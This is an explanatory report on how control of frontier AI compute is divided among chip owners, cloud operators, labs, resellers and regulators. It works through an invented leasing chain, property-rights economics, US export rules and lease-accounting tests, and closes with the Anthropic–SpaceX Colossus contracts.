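# Who controls frontier compute when it is leased, sublicensed or used through intermediaries

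## How frontier compute is owned, leased and resold

Frontier compute is the computing power of the large clusters of advanced AI chips that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. The company that uses it often does not own it. A developer may train a model on chips that a cloud company operates, in a landlord's building, with money from outside investors. The model then reaches the public through platforms and resellers that had no part in making it. Accountants, merger authorities and export-control officials, among others, have to determine who controls the compute in such an arrangement, and they do not all define control the same way.

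Public knowledge of these arrangements is incomplete. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents about AI companies to map a network of about 9,700 organisations. It describes the layers of the industry as fairly well understood, but the links between companies as sparsely documented. Its own map is also incomplete because public documents omit private deals. The paper also finds that the same company can appear at several layers, as when a cloud provider trains its own models, so "supplier" and "customer" describe a relationship more than a type of company.

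### From the chip to the finished model

The physical part of the chain starts with chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD and manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan, which makes chips to other companies' designs. Server makers build the chips into servers, and many servers wired together to work as one system form a cluster. Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathers data on AI and its inputs, so even the first sale may not show where a chip ends up.

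A cluster needs a building and a great deal of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a whole AI data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. The building and the servers can have different owners. Oracle, for example, leases its data centres and spends most of its capital on the equipment inside. A cluster also needs an operator, which installs the machines, replaces the ones that fail and holds administrator access, which usually lets it cut a customer off.

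*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how cloud companies could help to regulate AI, uses the term "compute provider" for a company that gives others access to computing power, usually over a network. In the most basic form of cloud service, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents computing capacity and runs its own software on it. The largest providers, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, are called "hyperscalers". Meta usually counts as one because of the size of its data centres, although it has no cloud division. Smaller and newer firms that concentrate on AI, such as CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, are called "neoclouds". Microsoft leases capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers, so a user may be two contracts away from the company that operates the hardware without knowing it.

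The provider identifies a customer by an account, which has a name, a means of payment and a set of credentials. Anyone with the credentials can start a job, so a broker or reseller can hold the account while its own customers run the jobs.

Training uses compute to produce model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Running the model mainly requires a copy of the weights and enough chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that suppliers can deny users access to physical chips, whereas trained models are easy to share and hard to restrict. Most users never hold the weights. Their software sends requests to the model over a network and receives answers through an application programming interface (API), which the developer may run itself or let a cloud company run. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation,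 & Prevention* (2025), a stakeholder analysis of AI supply chains, warns that intermediaries that fine-tune, monitor or deploy models for others can make these chains considerably more complex.

Several kinds of legal arrangement connect these layers. Under a lease, the customer pays for the right to use a particular asset, such as an identified set of servers, for an agreed period. A service contract obliges the supplier to deliver a result, such as a number of chip-hours a month, on equipment that the supplier chooses and maintains. A licence is permission to do something that the owner of intellectual property could otherwise forbid, such as running a copy of a model's weights. A sublicence is a licence granted by someone who is itself only a licensee. In delegation, one party lets another exercise a power on its behalf, as when the owner of a data centre hires an operator to decide which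 machines run which jobs.

Providers generally sell cloud capacity as a service. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) says that large customers' agreements typically commit the customer to a minimum spend and may promise dedicated capacity, which can bring a service close to a lease. People in the industry speak of "buying" and "selling" capacity, but Epoch AI prefers "renting" in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) because it makes clear that the customer owns none of the chips.

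### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, more than anyone else, and that Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. By Epoch AI's latest calculation, the five American hyperscalers owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

Epoch measures these shares in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on paper, count as 2.3 million. Performance on real work can differ from these peak rates. Google's one-quarter share is around five million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 20 million that vendors had sold by the end of 2025,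 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). These totals go out of date quickly. The computing power of the AI chips that vendors sell each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page.

Buyers rarely publish how many chips they have bought, so Epoch AI starts with the sellers, estimating total sales from their revenue and average prices. Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the world's AI compute, says its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch splits that half between individual buyers using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each buyer's reported capital spending. This takes considerable judgement. For example, analysts' figures implied that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. Had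 that share stayed flat in 2025, Meta would have spent a smaller proportion of its fast-growing capital budget on Nvidia products. That seemed wrong to Epoch, so it raised the estimate to about 13%.

Epoch AI counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves as theirs, and Huawei's chips as Chinese. It then runs a simulation that samples the uncertain inputs many times to produce a median and a range. For Google's own chips, the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. A significant minority of the world total is listed under "Other" without a full breakdown, and errors in that category can be large. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error involving Oracle's chips that had inflated the total by about 5%.

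Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* page aims to describe "which companies control the world's AI compute", but it assigns ownership informally, without a legal or financial test. It attributes chips behind a cloud service to the cloud company, whoever is using them. It may also list a technology company as the owner where outside investors hold part of the legal title through a joint venture or financing vehicle, as they will at Meta's Hyperion data centre.

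Counting compute by owner distorts the Chinese figure most, because a cluster abroad that a Chinese firm rents counts towards the cloud company that owns it. The figure covers only chips that mainland companies bought through official channels. Epoch AI has provided a separate estimate of smuggled chips since the end of April 2026. Just over 5% is therefore a fair estimate of the share of the world's stock that Chinese companies have bought, but it is a poor measure of how much compute Chinese developers can use.

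Owners are easier to count than users because sales appear in vendors' accounts, while rentals often leave no record that outsiders can see. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, published in September 2026, presents a separate count of users. It covers only five developers, all American, and is based mainly on their electrical capacity, their spending and Epoch's own analysis of large data centres.

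| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (median, H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, its parent |
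| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX, its parent |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, which fits Epoch AI's earlier, more tentative judgement that the five together used less than half of the world's operating AI compute. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, own very little of the compute they use. Much of Google's compute is unavailable to its subsidiary Google DeepMind, because Google rents a large part of it to other firms and needs some of the rest for its own products.

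It is also debatable who is using the compute when Amazon, Google and Microsoft host APIs for other developers' models. The developer earns money from the chips but may be unable to move them to its own research. Epoch AI follows the companies' bookkeeping. Anthropic pays for the chips behind its models on cloud platforms and books all the revenue, so Epoch counts them as Anthropic's. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's platform and did not pay for the chips, so Epoch does not try to add them to OpenAI's total. The choice may shift either developer's total by 10% to 25%. Two labs with much the same practical arrangement with a cloud company can therefore be counted differently. Epoch's count does not yet include Chinese developers, so neither of its collections lists the compute they rent abroad under their names.

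### Why owners rent out and developers rent

Developers rent compute largely to avoid the upfront cost of owning it, as *Governing Through the Cloud* explains. Colossus, the data-centre complex xAI built near Memphis, required about $6 billion in capital spending in 2024 alone. Renting 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour each, both figures from Epoch AI, would cost about $350 million a year. Developers who rent also don't have to find land, power and cooling.

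Providers can run chips more cheaply in very large numbers, and large AI systems need chips that sit close together. An owner can also earn money by renting out spare capacity. In 2026, SpaceX began renting all of Colossus 1, the first data centre in the Colossus complex, to Anthropic, a competitor of SpaceX's own AI lab.

Renting compute can still involve long commitments and heavy spending. Epoch AI cites one analyst firm's view that five-year contracts are typical, and its *Leading AI companies* page reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A customer spending that much may well have more say over a data centre than an ordinary tenant would, but how much depends on its contract.

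### An invented chain of companies

Real chains differ in so many details that it is hard to compare legal tests of control. The example below therefore uses an invented chain. Its companies and numbers are made up, but each arrangement has counterparts in the industry.

V is a financing vehicle, a company set up to own equipment and borrow against it. It owns 16,000 H100 chips in a data centre outside the United States. Cloud company C leases everything from V for four years and operates it. C also guarantees part of the equipment's resale value, so it bears some of the loss if the equipment later sells for less than an agreed amount.

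C rents 9,000 of the chips (56.25%) to L, a lab that develops AI models, and the other 7,000 (43.75%) to R, a reseller. R passes 1,000 of its chips (6.25% of the cluster) to K, a company in Singapore.

This is a modest cluster by 2026 standards. xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s in 2024, and Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's table of large data centres.

C is L's main supplier of compute and also sells L's model on its own platform. R resells access to that model as well.

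The shareholdings cut across the contracts:

| Company | Who owns it |
|---|---|
| V, owner of the chips | Fund F 80%, cloud company C 20% |
| L, the lab | Cloud company C 30%, without votes; other shareholders 70% |
| K, the Singapore company | P 25%, H 30%, other shareholders 45% |
| H, a shareholder in K | P 50%, other shareholders 50% |

P is headquartered in China and is on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that can receive controlled American goods and technology only under a licence. P owns shares in K directly and through H. K has a contract with R, R has one with C, and C leases the chips from their owner, V.

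## The separate powers that make up control

V owns all 16,000 chips in the invented chain but cannot log in to them. C can shut them down, but L decides what to train on them and can keep the finished model after C's lease ends. Each company could claim to control the compute and be partly right, because "control" covers several powers that different companies can hold.

### Seven powers over a cluster

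Title, or legal ownership, normally lets the holder sell the chips, borrow against them and take them back when a lease ends. Physical possession means having the machines in a place that one's own staff guard and can enter. Whoever has possession can repair a server, unplug it or, at worst, take it away.

The power to switch off compute can be more or less precise. An operator can usually suspend one customer's account and leave the rest running, whereas the electricity company can only cut off the whole site.

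Allocation of capacity is the power to decide how many chips each customer or team gets, and when. Choice of workload is the power to decide what those chips compute. Inside a single company the same managers may decide both, so the two powers are easy to confuse. In the invented chain, different companies hold them. C assigns 9,000 chips to L, and L decides whether to use them to train a new model or to answer users' questions.

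Inspection is the power to find out what is happening on the machines. Billing records show how many chip-hours an account has used, while access to the customer's code and data would show nearly everything. Inspection doesn't stop a job by itself, but a provider needs it to identify a dangerous job and stop only that one.

Possession of the outputs matters most when the output is a set of trained weights. Weights are easy to copy to another cluster and remain usable after a lease ends. If L left with the only copy of its weights, C would still have 9,000 valuable chips but not the model L had paid to train on them.

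Governments can hold some of these powers too. Sastry and colleagues describe three things policymakers can do through compute: track who is developing and using advanced AI, influence who gets to build it, and enforce rules. These correspond roughly to inspection, allocation and switching off, and a government doesn't need to own the chips to do any of them.

### Ownership without control

The problem of owners who lack control was familiar long before cloud computing. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931), the economist Gardiner Means argued that the everyday idea of ownership mixes interests in a business (the expectation of benefiting from it) with powers over it. When a child inherits a company, for example, the child has the interests but a guardian has the powers. Means proposed calling the interests "ownership", the powers "control" and the running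 of the business "management".

The Van Sweringen brothers stacked holding companies so that an investment of less than $20 million controlled eight major American railroads with assets of over $2 billion. Other investors had put up more than 99% of the money. Berle and Means (1932) wrote in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* that an investor who surrenders his wealth to those in control may become merely the "recipient of the wages of capital". Fund F, which owns 80% of V, is in much the same position. It has paid for most of the equity behind the chips and receives a share of the rent, but C runs the chips.

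Scholars have since disputed how widespread this separation is. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, surveyed the historical literature and accepted that the pattern varies among American public companies, but still found the separation an appropriate reference point. The distinction is useful for compute regardless of how often it applied to the corporations of 1932.

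Means also saw that outsiders can have some control, and that suppliers and bankers may have a good deal of it, as when a bank dictates policy to a company deeply in its debt. He therefore used "control" only for the major powers, and conceded that the line between major and minor powers is never sharp unless somebody draws it for a special purpose. Accounting, merger and export-control rules all draw such lines, for different purposes.

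Contracts divide powers too, but no contract covers everything. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) distinguishes specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights of control, which cover whatever the contract leaves open. In its example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a certain number of copies of a book. If the book sells well and the publisher wants more, but the contract has no provision for a second run, the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one.

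Something similar could happen at the invented data centre. Suppose a cooling failure leaves C able to run only 12,000 of the 16,000 chips, and no contract settles whose jobs stop first. C decides, and L might pay C to keep its jobs running. In Grossman and Hart's model, the parties renegotiate like this and always reach the efficient outcome in the end, and the residual right determines who pays whom for it. C's control might therefore increase L's bill without interrupting L's work.

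Grossman and Hart virtually define ownership as the power to exercise control, so they use "owner" for the party that Means would have called "the control". Their definition is awkward to apply to a lease. If C's lease grants it the use of the chips in general terms, C will probably decide any questions the lease leaves open about daily operation, while V decides those about selling the chips. Grossman and Hart also note that a company may be unable to sell a machine without the consent of lenders who hold it as collateral, which could well limit V's power to sell.

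They also suggest in a footnote that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right. If so, whether C may look at L's jobs could depend on who has the right to decide matters that their contract doesn't mention.

### Starting, stopping and what remains afterwards

A company has positive control if it can make something happen and negative control if it can prevent it. L has positive control over its 9,000 chips because it can start a training run without asking anyone. C has negative control because it can switch them off. Many parties can hold a veto over the same job, which runs only as long as none of them uses it. Sastry and colleagues discuss deliberately creating such vetoes through multiparty control to prevent risky training runs.

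Legal rights also don't always match what people can do in practice. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership*, a paper on the economics of property, criticises theorists of residual rights for implicitly assuming perfect enforcement. It argues that an asset has many attributes, and that other people may capture some of them when measuring and policing are costly. A chip's processing time is one such attribute. R's contract may forbid K to share its account, but K could give the password to P's engineers in a minute and R might never notice.

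If C stops paying rent, V may be entitled to recover its chips, but they are in a foreign building that C's staff guard. V would need C's cooperation or a court order, and possibly transport to remove the chips.

Control may also change when the contract ends. After four years the chips go back to V, which can lease them to someone else or sell them. L keeps its weights. C keeps neither the chips nor the weights unless it has agreed to renew or buy, but its resale guarantee still exposes it to a loss. By Means's definitions, C will then have an interest in the chips but little power over them.

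### How regulators have divided the same powers

US export-control officials have had to make similar distinctions. BIS runs a validated end-user (VEU) programme, which lets approved data centres receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. When BIS opened the programme to data centres in 2024, it could attach conditions to an approval, such as requiring the data centre to admit US inspectors, block particular people from access, or limit how much computing power it provided to entities of concern (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). An operator could pass the inspection and still break the limit on computing power.

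BIS went further in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), its published answers to questions about the rule, BIS acknowledged that different parties may own the data centre, physically secure it, own the computing equipment, control access through software (logical security) and have access to the compute. It wanted the owner of the compute to apply for approval. An owner that could not vouch for everything on the form had to name the other parties involved in running the data centre, and BIS could require written assurances from them.

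In the invented chain, V would have been the applicant. V is a financing vehicle and might not employ any engineers. It would have had to name C in its application. It is less clear that the application would have named R or K, because they are customers and do not help to run the data centre.

BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* set separate approval conditions for nearly every power. An approved company needed permission to transfer controlled chips to an entity headquartered in China. It also needed permission to rent infrastructure to a customer headquartered outside a list of allied countries for training the most advanced closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private). It could still rent the same customer capacity to run models, so the restriction depended on the workload as well as the customer.

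BIS was particularly careful about outputs. The approved company had to store the weights of these advanced models on devices that no other organisation used, and to monitor and cap the rate at which information left through every interface. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the company had to restrict that interface to a well-defined API. It also had to log usage, keep compliance records for five years and let BIS audit them. It needed a procedure for wiping and disposing of end-of-life chips.

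The rule that replaced this system also imposes duties on more than one party. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), they fall both on companies that supply the hardware and on those, such as data-centre operators, that possess it after export.

Governments also ask who controls compute at the national level, usually calling this sovereignty. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) divide the question into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that sell the chips. A country can be strong at one level and weak at another. The state where V's chips are located can send police into the building. C's home government can give orders to C, and both the United States and China have laws that can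 compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad. The chips come from Nvidia, so the US government has some control over the supply of replacements.

Hawkins and colleagues examined nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the global market. They counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large, interconnected data centres, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had AI chips, and only 24 of those countries had infrastructure for training. Most states therefore have no compute of this kind even at the level of territory. The census leaves out private clusters and does not record the tenant's nationality at any of the three levels, so K could rent chips in any of the 132 regions without changing the result.

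Some policies now treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* reports that the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers, with different requirements for European ownership and location depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that sovereignty products sold by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division and OpenAI can increase domestic control over infrastructure, data and the local deployment of models. A country that buys these products may still depend on a foreign company for the next generation of chips.

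### Does the off switch decide the matter?

It is too simple to say that whoever can switch the machines off controls them. The argument is that nobody can use the compute unless the machines are running, and the operator can stop them whenever it likes. On this view, the operator can dictate how others use the compute and therefore controls it, whatever the contracts provide. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a Portulans Institute paper on how countries outside the US–China duopoly might cooperate on AI, applies similar reasoning to states. It warns that whoever controls the underlying compute can disregard a country's rules when they matter most, unless the country has some capacity to fall back on.

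Economic theory offers support for the shortcut of treating control as a single power. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrow residual control to one right, the owner's ability to exclude others from an asset. They argue that this right is enough to give the owner influence over people as well as machines. Workers who need a machine will act partly in the interest of whoever can shut them out of it, because they will have to bargain with that person later.

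"Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm" uses a yacht to illustrate how ownership affects investment. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that will be worth 240 to one rich customer, but he can only cook it on board, and the parties cannot write a long-term contract in advance. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef, skipper and customer must all agree on a deal after the chef has learned the cuisine. An equal split gives the chef 80, so he would lose 20 and chooses not to learn. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef and the customer can replace the skipper and split the 240 between themselves. The chef gets 120, so he learns the cuisine. Ownership of the yacht changes the chef's decision even if the owner never excludes him from it. A lab deciding whether to adapt its software to one provider's chips is in a similar position.

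The yacht example is a good argument that exclusion brings bargaining power. The shortcut is an argument for a stronger claim, and each of its steps has a problem.

Switching off the chips stops anyone from using them, but it doesn't stop the use of what they have already produced. If L finished training last month and copied the weights elsewhere, C can neither undo the run nor recall the copy. L still needs chips to use the weights, and a great many to serve all its users. But running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so L may find enough elsewhere to continue on a smaller scale. C could prevent the weights from leaving by limiting outgoing data, as BIS required under the Diffusion Rule. C's hold over L would then come from possessing the outputs, and C would need L to accept the arrangement before training began.

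The operator, C, is technically able to stop the machines whenever it likes, but it may legally do so only where its contract reserves a shut-off or some law requires one. Otherwise it is in breach. At Epoch AI's price of $2 an hour for an H100, L's 9,000 chips earn C about $158 million a year. C could lose that income and owe L damages while still paying rent to V. It would also harm L, in which it holds a 30% stake.

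Threatening to shut off L's compute gives C a real advantage, because a shut-off would stop L's training run immediately, while a court may take years to award damages. The advantage is greater if L is racing a competitor. But L can work out how much C would lose from a shut-off, and it has little reason to give in to a threat it does not believe.

The weakest step is the last one, which assumes that the power to stop every use of the machines includes the power to dictate how others use them. C can refuse to run L's job, but that does not give it the staff, data or code to run a better one. C could demand that L change its plans as a condition of staying connected, but it would then need the power to inspect to check that L had complied.

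L may also be able to rent from another owner. In Hart and Moore's example, there are no other yachts nearby. If the chef and the customer could hire another boat as easily as another skipper, the owner would have little bargaining power. Large developers seem to understand this, since OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from several owners.

Even with several suppliers, L may not find one that has 9,000 connected chips idle. Moving also takes time, and software tuned for one kind of chip may run poorly on another. The leverage C gets from the off switch therefore depends heavily on the market. In a shortage, C can quickly find a new tenant and L can't find new chips, so cutting L off would lose C little revenue and hurt L badly. In a glut, C would struggle to replace L, and L could easily find chips elsewhere. C's leverage under the same contract could therefore drop from great to almost none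 in two years.

C, the electricity company and the host government can all stop the machines, and R can cut off K. If the power to stop the machines were enough for control, all of them would control the compute, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the operator does.

Hart and Moore contrast an employer, who can dismiss workers one at a time, with a customer of another firm, who can only stop dealing with the whole firm. C is like the employer because it can drop L and keep R. The electricity company would have to cut off everyone and lose C's business. The power to cut off one party is much more useful in bargaining than the power to cut off everyone, so C has a stronger claim to control than the electricity company. However, both C and R can cut off K alone, and neither chooses what K runs.

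### Who holds each power in the invented chain

The table assumes that V has no access to the systems and that each user keeps its own weights. P does not appear because it holds none of these powers directly and exercises any it has through K.

| Power | Holder during C's lease | Main limit | After the lease ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | V | Lenders may have to approve a sale | V, until it sells |
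| Physical possession | C | C must return the chips | V, once it has recovered them |
| Switching off | C, for every user; R, for K | Cost of breach and lost income | V or its next operator |
| Allocation of capacity | C, between L and R; R, among its own customers | Capacity already promised by contract | V or its next lessee |
| Choice of workload | L on 9,000 chips; K on 1,000; R or its other customers on 6,000 | Terms of use, and the suppliers' power to cut users off | Whoever rents the chips next |
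| Inspection | C, for hardware and its direct customers' accounts; R, for K's account | Privacy terms and encryption | V or its next operator, for new jobs only |
| Possession of outputs | L, K and R's other customers, each for its own; C may host a copy of L's model to sell access | C may use its copy only as L permits | Each user keeps its own; C's right to its copy depends on L's licence |

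## Leases and the right to direct use

To prepare its accounts, a company must decide whether each contract for someone else's equipment is a lease or a service. This depends on who controls the use of the equipment, so accountants have a detailed test of control, which they already apply to compute contracts. American companies follow ASC 842, which the Financial Accounting Standards Board issued in 2016. Companies in most other large economies follow IFRS 16, which the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) issued the same year. The two standards define a lease in nearly the same words.

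### How the test works

A contract contains a lease if it gives the customer the right to control the use of an identified asset for a period of time in return for payment, whatever the parties call the contract. The accountant applies the test when the contract begins and repeats it only if the terms change.

The accountant starts by looking for an identified asset. The contract can name one, for example by serial number, or the supplier can identify it by making a particular machine available. Part of an asset is enough if it is physically distinct, like one floor of a building. In an example both standards give, a customer with sole use of three particular strands of a 15-strand fibre-optic cable has an identified asset, but a customer entitled to the same amount of capacity somewhere in the cable does not.

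A named asset still fails this step if the supplier has a substantive right to substitute another. The right is substantive only if the supplier can in practice make the swap throughout the period and stands to gain from it, and a right to replace a broken machine doesn't count.

The customer must also be entitled to substantially all the economic benefits of using the asset during the period. Neither standard puts a number on "substantially all", though accountants often work with about 90%. These benefits include rent from subletting but not profit from reselling the asset, because that profit comes from owning it.

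Finally, the customer must have the right to direct the asset's use. Usually this means it can change how and for what purpose the asset is used, including what the asset produces, when and how much. If the contract fixes those decisions in advance, the customer has this right only if it operates the asset itself or designed the asset in a way that determined them.

A customer can direct the use of a machine that the supplier runs day to day. In another of the standards' examples, a customer buys all the electricity from a particular power plant for ten years and tells the supplier how much to generate and when. The customer has a lease, even though the supplier's staff run the plant. In a further example, a supplier installs a server and maintains it for three years. This is also a lease, because the customer decides what data to store on the server and how to fit it into its own operations.

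Accountants care most about who chooses a cluster's workloads and allocates its capacity. Legal title does not matter, and an operator can possess the machines and be able to shut them down without having the right to direct their use.

### Dedicated, reserved and on-demand capacity

On-demand cloud capacity almost always fails at the first step because the customer asks for eight chips for an afternoon and the provider supplies whichever eight are free. An API customer is even further from having a lease. In 2019 the committee that interprets IFRS standards considered customers who use a supplier's software on the supplier's cloud, and concluded that a customer who receives only access is receiving a service.

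Reserved capacity is harder to classify. The provider promises to keep a certain number of chips available, and the customer promises to pay whether or not it uses them. But the provider usually chooses the machines. With a large, uniform fleet, it can move the customer to other machines at little cost, and may gain by doing so if it wants to retire old servers or fill gaps between jobs. A contract like this is a service rather than a lease, regardless of how much the customer has promised to pay.

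A contract for a dedicated cluster reserves particular servers or a whole hall for one customer, who decides what to run on them. This is normally a lease, even if the provider's engineers do all the maintenance.

Anthropic has both infrastructure service contracts and equipment leases. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on the company's confidential prospectus, lists at least $111.1 billion owed to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft as infrastructure service obligations. It separately lists about $161.2 billion of equipment leases related to the chip company Broadcom. Anthropic has also begun to lease chips directly and place them in dedicated data centres that others operate for it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. It can then make separate commitments for the building and the hardware inside.

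### The invented chain

H100s usually come eight to a server, so V's 16,000 chips fill 2,000 servers. C leases all of them. V can't substitute other servers because it has none to offer and no staff to install them. C collects all the benefits of use, including the rent from L and R, and decides who gets which chips. Assuming V may not withdraw the chips while C pays, C has a four-year lease. C records a debt to V for the rent and an asset for the right to use the servers.

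C's guarantee of part of the resale value doesn't change this, because it concerns what the chips are worth after C has finished with them. Whether C must also put V itself on its books depends on a separate test of power over an entity. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors describe a real lease of this kind, in which a vehicle bought Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic and carries about $35 billion of debt.

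Suppose the contract for L's 9,000 chips names 1,125 servers, lets C replace only faulty ones and allows L to run any lawful job. L then has a lease, and C is both a tenant and a landlord.

Suppose instead that the contract promises "9,000 H100s" and lets C choose the servers. L would still have a lease, although the contract resembles one for reserved capacity. C has rented out the whole cluster, so it could only swap L's servers for R's, which would interrupt two customers for little gain. C's right to substitute is therefore probably not substantive, and a customer that can't readily tell must presume that it isn't. If C had another 50,000 H100s next door, the same contract could well be for a service. The classification thus depends on C's spare stock, which L may know nothing about.

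R rents 875 servers. If its contract names the servers and allows subletting, R has a lease even if it never runs a job of its own on them, because it collects the benefits by subletting and directs the use by choosing who gets the servers. If R then gives K 125 named servers to use as K likes, K has a lease too. Each of those 125 servers then has one owner, V, and three companies (C, R and K) that each control its use under a separate contract.

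The standards allow this because the accountant tests each contract between the two parties that signed it. As a result, the test does not always identify a single controller.

The accounting result is worse if R instead sells chip-hours to K from a pool of 7,000 chips, using whichever are free. K is then buying only a service, so in accounting terms R controls the use of the chips, even though K alone decides what they compute.

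### Clauses that give control back to the owner

L's lease may leave C several ways to interfere. The table lists clauses that C and L might have agreed to, with the usual effect of each.

| Clause | What C could do | Effect on L's lease |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable-use rules | Forbid certain workloads, such as cyberattacks | None, if L still has a real choice of work |
| Suspension | Stop L's jobs at once over unpaid bills, a security threat or a suspected breach | None, if C needs a cause of this kind |
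| Termination on notice | End the contract without giving a reason | Can shorten the lease, but only if L may leave too |
| Priority for the owner's workloads | Take chips back for its own jobs | Can turn the lease into a service |
| Audit | Check L's records or what it runs | None |
| Limits on subletting | Refuse customers that L wants to bring in | None |

The standards treat most of these terms as protective rights, which safeguard the supplier's property or staff or keep the supplier within the law. These rights define what the customer may do, but don't by themselves stop the customer from directing the use.

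They can still matter a great deal to L. If C may rewrite its acceptable-use rules whenever it likes and suspend L while it investigates a suspected breach, it could halt a training run on a weak suspicion and take a month to find that L had done nothing wrong. L's accountant might have had no reason to doubt that the contract was a lease when L signed it.

The accounting test most closely reflects engineering constraints when applied to priority clauses. If C may take back up to 2,000 of L's 9,000 chips whenever it is short, L can count on only 78% of the capacity. That is well below 90%, so L probably has no lease unless the contract identifies 7,000 chips that C cannot take. If C may take back only 500, L can count on 94% and probably has a lease. In either case, a run spread across all 9,000 chips would have to stop and restart when C took some back.

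For accounting purposes, the length of a lease depends on who can end it. If both parties can leave without the other's permission and without a significant penalty, the lease lasts only until the first date on which either could be out. If only the customer can leave, the accountant has to judge whether it is reasonably certain to stay. If only the owner can leave, the whole period counts, because the customer must keep paying for as long as the owner wants.

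So if C alone could end L's three-year contract on 30 days' notice, L would record a three-year lease, even though it could rely on having the chips for only the next 30 days. The three-year term is a reasonable measure of what L may owe, but a misleading measure of L's control, because it includes time when C could end L's access.

### Anthropic and Colossus

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are the best-documented case of a frontier developer renting from a competitor. The contracts cover Colossus and Colossus II, which SpaceX's *S-1/A* describes as a group of data centres in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi. Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would use all the capacity at Colossus 1, which it said was more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips.

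Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had struggled to connect this site to its other data centres because of network delays and mismatched chips, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX itself said it could "monetize unused compute capacity", as quoted in The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

SpaceX said in its share-offering documents on 20 May that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June. Either party could terminate on 90 days' notice. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduces the passage, which calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements".

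Both the price and the exit date have since changed. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares SpaceX's final prospectus with the registration statement that Anthropic filed in October.

| Term | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total if nobody leaves early | $43.75–46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
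| End of term | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| Capacity | About 325,000 Nvidia chips across Colossus and Colossus II | Larger, with full delivery expected in December 2026 |
| Earliest notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Length of notice | 90 days, either party | 90 days, either party |

The $1.25 billion a month that many reports still give is therefore out of date. Cape Fear calculated the June totals, and the October figure is a maximum.

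On 28 May, Elon Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had not made a multi-year commitment to lease Colossus to Anthropic. CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic* reproduces the post, in which he described a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day notice period "thereafter". He said that SpaceX had asked for the short term, and that he had warned that SpaceX "might need it back" if compute became very scarce. He also promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp".

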